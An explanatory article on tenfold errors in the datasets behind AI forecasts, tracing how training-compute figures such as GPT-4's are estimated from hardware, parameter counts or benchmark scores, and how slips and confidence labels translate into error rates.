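# Order-of-magnitude errors in datasets used for AI forecasting

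## What data do AI forecasts rest on, and what counts as an order-of-magnitude error?

A figure is off by one order of magnitude (OOM) when it is ten times too high or too low. Errors of that size matter in AI forecasting because forecasters usually fit a line through past figures, such as the amount of computation that went into each year's largest models, and extend it. The past figures come from a handful of public datasets. Many entries are estimates, since several of the largest AI companies no longer publish how big their models are or how they trained them, and some of the estimates have been badly wrong.

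### The datasets and their keepers

The most important dataset is the AI Models database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. By November 2026 it covered more than 3,700 machine learning models going back to 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The database began as the data for one report, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Epoch AI says its staff have since added models from literature reviews, conference proceedings, press releases and readers' suggestions, and that an automated search looks for new releases every week.

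For each model, Epoch AI tries to record the developer, the date, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numerical weights), the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) and the cost. Of 3,731 models, however, it had a parameter count for 64%, training compute for 38% and a cost for only 6% (225 models).

Two widely read publications take their model figures from Epoch. Our World in Data's chart *Notable AI models* uses a copy from 26 November 2026 and colours each model by whether the developer reported its training compute or Epoch estimated it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of a yearly statistical report, uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and includes a warning that the dataset is a manual selection and not a census. Finding the same number in all three places is therefore not independent confirmation. The copies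 also inherit gaps in the data. For example, parameter counts in the AI Index have stayed near one trillion for three years, but frontier companies have stopped reporting them, and Stanford HAI thinks the flat line probably understates the real growth.

Other datasets record what models can do. Epoch AI keeps scores on more than 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, keeps a leaderboard of each system's score and cost per task. Some leaderboard figures are not full measurements. According to the footnotes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, one score is an estimate from partial testing, and one model's costs are provisional, based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices until ARC Prize can retest the model.

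Many recent forecasts use a data series kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The series tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is measured. METR has over a hundred tasks, nearly all in software. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of successful attempts. For the rest, it uses expert guesses or times from quality checks. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of success against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which was around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

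In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out that November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### FLOP, logarithmic charts and doubling times

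The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. Training totals are huge, so people write them as powers of ten. Epoch's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. Suppose the largest model in some year took exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. At that pace its successors look like this:

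| Years later | Training compute (FLOP) | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 25.0 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 26.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 27.1 |

On an ordinary chart, the FLOP column would rise so steeply that the early years would look flat. A logarithmic chart in effect plots the right-hand column, so steady multiplication appears as a straight line, here with a slope of 0.7 OOM a year. A doubling is about 0.30 OOM, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30, so the doubling time is 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months. A tenfold rise takes about 17 months.

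Logarithmic charts make a tenfold error look small. The vertical axis of Stanford HAI's chart of training compute since 2003 spans about 18 orders of magnitude. A point that is ten times too high therefore sits about one eighteenth of the chart's height above its correct position, which few readers would notice.

### From a leak to a policy document

GPT-4's training compute is a good figure to follow through the whole chain because OpenAI did not publish it. On 10 July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023) published what they presented as the model's technical details in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for paying subscribers to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported that the details soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin. One repost of the leaked text, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives the training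 compute as about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days.

Epoch AI's own figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵, which it attributes to "secondhand reporting" on the hardware and the duration, without naming the report. The leak is very likely the source. The two figures differ by only about 2%, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), which takes GPT-4's duration from Epoch's database, gives the same 90 to 100 days. Epoch acknowledges that the evidence is weak, and its documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" entry, the least certain of its three confidence labels.

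Other figures are calculated from the GPT-4 estimate. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model had used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. From that, Epoch AI calculated 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, then raised the entry to 10²⁵ because an earlier and weaker Inflection model had already used that much. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. If the GPT-4 estimate were ten times too low, the data centre could do only about two.

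GPT-4 is one of the labelled points in the AI Index's chart comparing American and Chinese models. It also features prominently in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the training costs of 41 frontier models from Epoch's database and found that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Those estimates were based on chip-hours rather than FLOP, but the chip-hours for GPT-4 almost certainly come from the same secondhand account of how many chips were used and for how many days.

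"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" predicts that the most expensive training run will cost about a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The forecast starts from GPT-4, the most expensive model in the paper's dataset at $40 million, and assumes that costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. Over the 3.8 years from March 2023 to the start of 2027, costs would grow about 28-fold, to $1.1 billion. GPT-4 is only one of the 41 models used to estimate the growth rate, but it is the only starting point for the extrapolation, so an error in its estimated cost would change the forecast by about the same factor.

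Other forecasts also use compute figures. Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that matters for regulation, by 2026, and that over 200 would by 2030.

The last step is the policy document. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission explains that the Act presumes a model above the threshold has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and its provider takes on extra duties. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, puts the cost of training such a model at "tens of millions of Euros" and cites Epoch's cost study. That wording would still be accurate if the estimate were off by a factor of two, but not by a factor of ten. It is also hard for people outside the companies to tell which models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that 33 models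 were above it and identified another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out.

### Four things that people call errors

Critics of these datasets use the word "error" for at least four different things, and only some of them reach a factor of ten.

An **entry error** is a recorded figure that is wrong because of a typo, a unit mistake or a false assumption. The clearest example is a lost decimal point, which makes a figure wrong by exactly one OOM. Just after the GPT-4 leak, the headline of Longport's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023) gave the model 18 trillion parameters, while The Decoder reported about 1.8 trillion. The article's own text described GPT-4 as more than ten times the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but 18 trillion would make it more than a hundred times the size.

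In a briefing for corporate compliance teams, Tech Jacks Solutions gave the current growth of training compute as "~44x annually" and credited Epoch AI. Epoch's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4x, so the briefing almost certainly dropped the decimal point. An error in a growth rate is much worse than an error in a single entry because it compounds. After three years, 44-fold annual growth gives a total 1,000 times too high. DataHub, which hosts a mirror of Epoch's database, makes a smaller copying error by describing it as having about 21,000 entries, roughly six times too many.

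**Wide but honest uncertainty** is not really an error. METR (2026) gives its time horizons error bars of about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider ones for recent models. Epoch's "Speculative" label allows for a factor of about 31 either way. If OpenAI announced that training GPT-4 took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch would have to triple its entry. The new value would still lie well inside Epoch's published range, so the mistake would be in having quoted the old number without that range.

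A **definition mismatch** occurs when a reader takes a figure that is right for one quantity as the figure for another. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times their $40 million estimate for the training run. Both figures can be right, because the $40 million covers only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. At the paper's depreciation rate, hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, so a run of about three months accounts for a small part of the purchase price. The $40 million is the right figure for what a training run uses up, but someone who used it to estimate how much money a newcomer would have to raise would be 1.3 OOMs below the $800 million needed.

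Readers can easily confuse time horizons in the same way. METR's headline numbers are for software tasks, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

A small mismatch between growth rates can compound into an order-of-magnitude error. The AI Index's figure of 3.3-fold growth a year is for the world's total AI computing capacity, while Epoch's 5-fold figure is for the compute used in single frontier training runs. A forecast that used one rate in place of the other would be off by about 50% after one year and by a factor of ten after five and a half years.

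Finally, **mistakes in the later analysis** occur when someone processes sound data wrongly. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a term in the curve-fitting that limits extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less (METR, 2026). A 20% drop is about a tenth of an OOM, well inside the error bars METR had published.

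## How is training compute estimated, and where can a factor of ten enter?

When a developer publishes a model's total training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure into its database. Most developers don't publish one, so Epoch's staff estimate it from other public information, using two main methods. One multiplies the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran. The other counts the arithmetic operations that a model of a given size must perform to process its training data. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which assembled compute figures for 123 systems, traces both methods to a 2018 analysis of 15 systems by Amodei and Hernandez.

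According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, Epoch's staff count operations when they can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how heavily the chips were used. When neither method works, they turn to test scores, remarks about cost, or comparison with similar models.

### Chips, time and speed

The hardware formula is:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

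The peak is the highest speed the manufacturer lists for a given number format. Utilisation is the share of that peak the training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so large runs typically reach only 30 to 50%.

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI that generates pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took "roughly 2500 V100-days", the V100 being an NVIDIA chip. The calculation is then:

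2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Only the 2,500 days came from OpenAI. The 0.3 is a typical utilisation, and the speed depends on the number format, which OpenAI did not state. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 125 trillion FLOP/s for the V100's tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, and 15.7 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed the faster, 16-bit format because a large company had trained the model and would have had engineers to optimise the run. With the slower speed, the same formula gives 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth as much.

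*Med-BERT*, which describes a model that predicts disease from hospital records, reports a week of training on a single V100, but it too omits the number format. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of 4. That is less than the eightfold difference in peak speeds, perhaps because few programs get the full benefit of tensor cores.

Utilisation varies more than the usual 30 to 50% suggests. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists values from 10%, for a team that makes little effort to optimise, to 75%, for some small models on a single chip. GPT-3 reached about 25% and Google's LaMDA 56.5%. Most developers don't publish their utilisation. When Epoch AI analysed what had driven the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

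### Counting the operations

For most language models, the counting method reduces to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4 more operations, for a total of about 6. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's list of the largest models.

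The 6 is a rule of thumb. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training, uses 6 but notes that measured values usually fall between 5 and 8. Some of this spread comes from whether recomputation is counted. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) in effect uses 8, because its software discards intermediate results to save memory and then recomputes them. The chips perform these extra operations, but training doesn't strictly require them. Epoch's database has separate fields for utilisation with and without this recomputation, as DataHub's copy shows, and mixing them up causes an error of a third.

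Developers can count training operations directly instead of using the rule of thumb. *Apertus* (2025) published a short script that adds up all the major operations, along with the result, 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version of the open Swiss model Apertus.

None of this comes near a factor of ten. The large errors come from putting the wrong parameter count or token count into the formula.

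The most common mistake with current models is to count total parameters instead of active ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks ("experts"), so only some of the parameters are used to process it. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, with 21 billion active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. Training compute estimated from the active count is 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Epoch AI treats as the true value. The total count gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is 11 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

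Some parameters are used in almost no arithmetic, even in an ordinary model. Med-BERT has about 17 million parameters, but nearly 16 million of them form a table with one row for each of 82,000 diagnosis codes. The model looks up rows in this table rather than multiplying by it. The six layers that do the arithmetic have about 1 million parameters in total. Using all 17 million in the formula gives an estimate about eight times too high, even after allowing for attention (the comparison of each token with the others), which the formula ignores. In large language models, the table holds a small share of the parameters, so this error mostly affects small or unusual models.

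Overlooking repeated passes over the data can cause the largest error. The formula uses the number of tokens processed, not the number in the dataset. *Med-BERT* describes more than 45 million training steps of 32 patients each, or 1.4 billion patient records, from a training set of about 20 million patients. The model therefore processed each patient's record about 70 times. An estimate based on the size of the dataset alone would be almost two OOMs too low.

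### Checking ImageGPT both ways

Epoch AI recommends using both methods where possible and comparing the results. For the few models where its staff could do this, the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This agreement is reassuring, but the comparison was possible only for models with unusually good documentation.

ImageGPT does much worse. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, the model's technical paper, give iGPT-L 1.362 billion parameters and a million training steps of 128 images each. They trained it on images of 32 × 32 pixels and of 48 × 48, with one token per pixel. The counting formula gives:

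- 32 × 32: 6 × 1.362 × 10⁹ × 128 × 10⁶ × 1,024 = 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP
- 48 × 48: 6 × 1.362 × 10⁹ × 128 × 10⁶ × 2,304 = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI didn't say which image size took 2,500 V100-days, but the hardware estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP is 3 to 8 times the count for either size. If both the count and the 2,500 days are right, the chips reached only 4 to 9% of their tensor-core peak, which would be very poor. Measured against the 32-bit peak, the count for the smaller images implies a utilisation of 32%, which is ordinary. OpenAI probably did not get tensor-core speeds, which would make Epoch's standard example of the hardware method too high by half an OOM or more.

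The paper also contains a misprint that would have caused a much larger error. Its text gives iGPT-L 1.4 million parameters, but its results table and OpenAI's announcement both give about 1.4 billion.

### Slips in two worked examples

Epoch AI demonstrates the counting method on the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the larger of its two versions. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, had already given a figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 3.3 times higher. The correct figure lies between the two.

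The paper's figure comes from the hardware method, which here multiplies eight P100 chips by 3.5 days and by 9.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Vaswani and colleagues describe that speed as an estimate of what the chip can sustain. But the P100's peak for 32-bit arithmetic is 10.6 trillion FLOP/s in one version (NVIDIA data sheet) and 9.3 trillion in another (NVIDIA). The calculation therefore assumes that the chips ran at or near full speed throughout.

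Epoch AI's count has a different error, in the input size of the attention layers. This Transformer represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, and each attention layer passes the list to 16 "heads". Each head takes all 1,024 numbers as input and outputs 64, but Epoch AI entered 64 for both sizes. Correcting the input size raises the compute for an attention layer from 2.6 million to 8.5 million FLOP per token, and the total for training to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula gives nearly the same total: 6 × 213 million parameters × 7.5 billion tokens = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

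The gap of 3.3 is thus a factor of 1.3 from Epoch's mistake times a factor of 2.5 from leaving out utilisation. The corrected count implies that the chips ran at 36 to 42% of their peak, which is well within the normal range, so about 9 × 10¹⁸ is probably close to the true value.

Epoch AI also calculated the number of parameters, which should have exposed the slip. It got 210 million and noted that this matches the 213 million in the paper, but the figures match only because two mistakes happen to cancel almost exactly. The wrong input size removes about 53 million parameters from the attention layers, while Epoch added a similar number by counting three separate vocabulary tables when the Transformer has a single table that it uses in three places.

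Each training step used 25,000 tokens of the source language and 25,000 of the target language. Putting all 50,000 into the short formula gives 1.9 × 10¹⁹, close to the published figure, but this match is also a coincidence. The calculation is wrong because source tokens go through one half of the network and target tokens through the other.

Epoch AI's current documentation has a larger mistake in its formula for convolutional layers, which image models use to slide small filters across an image. The compute for such a layer scales with the area of the filter times the area of the image. The older guide's table of formulas correctly gives it as 2 × K² × C × H × W × D ÷ S², where K is the width of the filter, H and W are the height and width of the image, C is the number of input channels, D is the number of filters and S is the step size. The current documentation gives 2 × H² × W² × C ×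 D ÷ S², which leaves out the area of the filter and squares the area of the image.

The older guide uses this wrong version in a worked example, an invented model that reads 400 × 400 pixel images with 5 × 5 filters. Epoch AI gets 1.0 × 10¹² FLOP for the convolutional layer, 6,400 times the correct figure of 1.6 × 10⁸. This makes the estimate of the model's total training compute about 700 times too high. The example doesn't affect the estimate for any real model, but anyone who applied the printed formula to one could be wrong by several OOMs.

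### Estimating compute from test scores

For many of the best-known models, developers have published neither the hardware nor the size. In these cases, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch's staff fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. They then use the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. If they have scores on several benchmarks, they take the median of the estimates.

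Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was known, hiding the figures for one or a few models at a time and estimating them from scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V2 scored unusually well for the compute it used, and the method can't distinguish a more efficient model from a larger one.

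That weakness gets worse with time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so curves fitted to older models overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch's staff declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. They also don't apply it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their scores by doing more computation when they answer.

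Compute estimates from the S-shaped curve are less reliable near the top, where the curve flattens. On a standard logistic curve, a rise in score from 90 to 95% corresponds to nearly four times as many orders of magnitude of compute as a rise from 50 to 55%. A few faulty questions or a slightly better prompt can therefore change the compute estimate for a top model substantially.

Estimates made in this way should be left out of any study of how scores depend on compute. A model with such an estimate lies near the fitted curve by construction, because its compute was estimated from that curve. Including it would make the relationship look tighter than it is. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these entries and records the estimation method in a separate field so that they can. Someone who downloads the data and plots every point without seeing this warning will include them.

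### How small slips reach a factor of ten

Inconsistent counting of operations is another common source of error. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because the chip performs them in a single instruction. Epoch AI counts two, as chipmakers do when they state peak speeds, so a developer who relies on such software may publish a total that is half of what Epoch would record.

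The other concerns sparsity, which lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its calculations and doubles its listed speed. Sparsity doesn't help with ordinary training, but marketing material often leads with the doubled number. For NVIDIA's H100, the doubled number is about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the one to use for training is about 1,000 trillion.

| Slip | Size of the error | Direction |
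|---|---|---|
| Repeated computation included in the count | 1.3× | Too high |
| Utilisation of 50% assumed when it was 30%, or the reverse | 1.7× | Either |
| Multiply-add counted as one operation | 2× | Too low |
| Peak speed quoted with sparsity | 2× | Too high |
| Utilisation left out | 2 to 3× | Too high |
| Wrong number format | 4× (Med-BERT), up to 8× on a V100 | Either |
| Lookup table counted as arithmetic | 8× (Med-BERT) | Too high |
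| Total parameters used instead of active ones | 11× (DeepSeek-V2) | Too high |
| Repeated passes over the data left out | 70× (Med-BERT) | Too low |
| Base model or later training left out | No fixed limit | Too low |

The last row concerns developers who start from an existing model and train it further, as many do. Epoch AI includes the original model's compute in the total and records fine-tuning, the later adjustment for a particular use, in its own column. If a developer reports only the final stage, the figure could be too low by any factor.

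Most of these errors are well below a factor of ten, but they multiply. Suppose an analyst uses the peak speed with sparsity (2× too high), assumes the wrong number format (4×) and guesses 50% utilisation when the real value was 30% (1.7×). If all three errors raise the estimate, it is 13 times too high. If the format and utilisation errors are each independently as likely to lower the estimate as raise it, the chance of that 13-fold error is one in four. The other three equally likely results are too high by a factor of 4.8, too low by a factor of 1.2 and too low by a factor of 3.3. Because errors can offset one another, an estimate with several mistakes can still look plausible, as the Transformer's parameter count did.

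### GPT-4

Epoch's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses the hardware method with secondhand inputs, very probably the leaked 25,000 A100 chips and 90 to 100 days. An A100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so at full speed the run would have come to:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch's estimate is a third of that maximum, which corresponds to an ordinary utilisation of 33%. If the leaked hardware and duration are right, the true figure can't be more than about three times higher, because the chips can't exceed their peak. It could be ten times lower only if utilisation was about 3%, which is hard to believe of a project on this scale. A tenfold error would almost certainly have to come from the leaked figures.

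The leak also contains the inputs for the counting method, about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which give 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The close agreement shows that the leaked details are consistent with one another, which invented ones might not be, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both sets of numbers come from the same leak. Using the leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters instead of the active parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times too high.

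### Which recent figures are disclosed and which are guesses

Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP, only one has a total that Epoch took directly from the developer: Inflection-2, from 2023. Eight have no number at all. The twelve that companies released or announced in 2025 are as follows:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and company statements |
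| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens (training unfinished) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Comparison with other models |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Remarks about cost |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 | None | Quality of output and the developer's resources |

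Only the figures for Llama 4 Behemoth and Pangu Ultra are based on published parameter and token counts. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts from comments suggesting that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range is wide because the result depends on the assumed training cost, hourly GPU price and utilisation. At $40 million, $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, the run comes to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $80 million, $2 per hour and 50% utilisation, it comes to 7.2 × 10²⁵, and 8-bit arithmetic could double that.

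The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute from benchmark scores looks too low. In a study of OpenAI's spending on compute, Epoch AI estimates that a training run, very probably GPT-4.5's, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30 to 50% utilisation, that is between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1.5 to 11 times the benchmark-based estimate. GPT-4.5 probably used more compute than any model on which Epoch tested the benchmark-based method, so the method's 2.2-fold average error is a poor guide to its error for GPT-4.5.

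The list stops in mid-2025 and has no row for GPT-5 or any frontier model of 2026. Epoch AI gives no total for GPT-5, but it thinks OpenAI used less compute for the model's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. If experiments are included, Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5.

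## How often are compute figures wrong by a factor of ten?

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for training-compute figures, which would require recalculating a random sample of entries in Epoch AI's database from their sources and counting the mistakes. The existing evidence is indirect: the database's own margins of error, one small test of an automated field, and a rare case in which a developer released numbers that an analyst had already estimated. This evidence suggests that a few per cent of the compute figures are probably wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that most of these are guesses about models whose developers disclosed little.

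### The closest thing to an audit

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and asked whether it could support forecasts. Costa took most of the compute values unchanged from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, so the audit covers which figures exist but not whether they are correct. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, had one.

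Epoch AI lists "auditing accuracy" among the subjects of its documentation, and an earlier manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, made the database manager responsible for periodic spot checks. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published the results. Another of its datasets suggests that they could be surprising. Epoch AI now puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% or more. Nobody could have known that rate without checking, though it doesn't carry over to compute figures.

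### What the dataset's authors expected

In the 2022 paper that started the database, Sevilla and colleagues distinguished uncertain inputs, such as utilisation, from wrong arithmetic. They were not very worried about uncertain inputs. They had estimated a few models' compute both from the hardware and from the parameters and training data, and they expected most figures to be accurate within a factor of about two. The two methods agree more closely in a later example from the documentation. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the hardware, assuming 40% utilisation, and 8.4 × 10²³ from the parameters and tokens.

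Sevilla and colleagues were more worried about arithmetic. They had attached the working for each estimate to its spreadsheet cell so that anyone could check it, but readers had suggested few corrections, and they expected incorrect calculations to be "a significant source of error". The factor of two therefore applies only to estimates that were calculated correctly. When they tested how uncertainty affected their growth trends, they varied each figure by no more than that factor, so the test did not cover tenfold errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

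The small number of corrections could mean that there are few mistakes or that few people are checking. Epoch's slip in the Transformer calculation favours the second explanation. It has been in the documentation since 2022, even though it is in a worked example about one of the best-known models in the field, and entries for obscure models get far less attention.

### What the confidence labels imply

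Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined its confidence labels as 90% intervals. Calculating an error rate from an interval requires assuming a distribution for the errors. The usual choice for quantities like these is log-normal, which means the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and a figure is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. For a Speculative entry, the interval extends 1.5 OOMs each way, so one standard deviation is 1.5 ÷ 1.645 = 0.91 OOM. A tenfold error is then 1.10 standard deviations from the centre, and 27% of a bell curve lies at least that far out. The same calculation for all three labels gives:

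| Label | 90% interval | Standard deviation | Wrong by 10× or more | Wrong by 100× or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× (about 0.5 OOM) | 0.30 OOM | 0.1% | Almost never |
| Likely | ±10× (1 OOM) | 0.61 OOM | 10% | 0.1% |
| Speculative | ±31× (about 1.5 OOM) | 0.91 OOM | 27% | 3% |

In November 2026 the database had compute figures for 1,429 models. If every one were Confident, the labels would imply one or two tenfold errors, and if every one were Speculative, about 390. Epoch AI's documentation gives no totals by label, but anyone who counts the labels in the downloadable data can use this formula:

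expected tenfold errors ≈ 0.001 × Confident + 0.10 × Likely + 0.27 × Speculative

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the compute figures are Confident, 20% Likely and 10% Speculative. The formula then gives about 69 tenfold errors, or 5% of all the figures. Only one of the 69 would be among the thousand Confident figures.

On the database's main page, Epoch AI describes Likely records as accurate "within a factor of 10x". This is easy to misread because it leaves out the 90% in the full definition, under which one in ten of these records could be off by more than a factor of ten.

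The rates in the table for Likely and Speculative entries are probably too high, partly because each label describes the most uncertain of three values: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. Compute is usually the most uncertain, but where it isn't, the compute figure is more certain than its label indicates.

Each label also covers a wide range of uncertainty. Epoch AI uses Med-BERT as an example of a Likely entry because the unknown number format could change its compute by a factor of 4, too much for Confident. If a factor of 4 is the true 90% interval, the chance of a tenfold error is 0.6%, not 10%. The Speculative label can also be too cautious. In Epoch's tests of benchmark-based estimates, the largest error was well under a factor of ten.

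The 0.1% figure is probably too low for Confident entries. Epoch AI marks an entry Confident when the developer reported all the details directly, because "there is little room for error". That is true of the estimation, but someone can still mistype a number or misread a unit, and the developer's own paper can be wrong. These mistakes don't follow a bell curve. A decimal point one place off causes a tenfold error however well documented the model is. If only one Confident entry in a hundred had a tenfold error, such errors would be about ten times as common as the label implies.

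The meaning of the labels also changed in June 2024. Before then, they depended on how many assumptions Epoch's staff had made and had no interval attached. Epoch's changelog records the new definition but no review of the older entries, so some of them may still have labels assigned under the old definition.

### Slips that the labels leave out

Epoch AI uses a language model to classify the number format in which developers trained each model in its dataset. On a validation set of 192 models, the error rate was 4%, or seven or eight models. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%.

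Few of those mistakes could cause a tenfold error in training compute. The counting method doesn't use the number format, and confusing two 16-bit formats usually leaves the chip's peak speed unchanged. The larger errors come from mistaking 32-bit training for 16-bit, or the reverse, in an estimate based on hardware. The error can exceed the eightfold difference on a V100 if the analyst doesn't know the chip either. In that case, Epoch AI recommends using the average speed of the chips researchers used that year. Its averages for 2018 are 9.4 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 110 trillion in 16-bit, a ratio of 12. For 2019 to 2021 the ratio is about 6 to 7.

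The 4% figure is more useful as a rough guide to how often an automated reader gets a simple fact about a model wrong. Nobody has published a similar rate for token counts or training times, where a misreading makes the compute figure wrong too.

Even an analyst who copied every figure correctly would reproduce the mistakes in the papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system that looks for errors in published AI research. In one 2018 conference paper, the system found a dataset described as having 30 million pairs of examples when it had about 0.3 million. The paper also reported training on the first 15 million pairs, about 50 times as many as existed. An analyst who put 15 million into the counting formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of 50 or more. Under Epoch's rules, the entry could still be rated Confident, because the paper reported the number.

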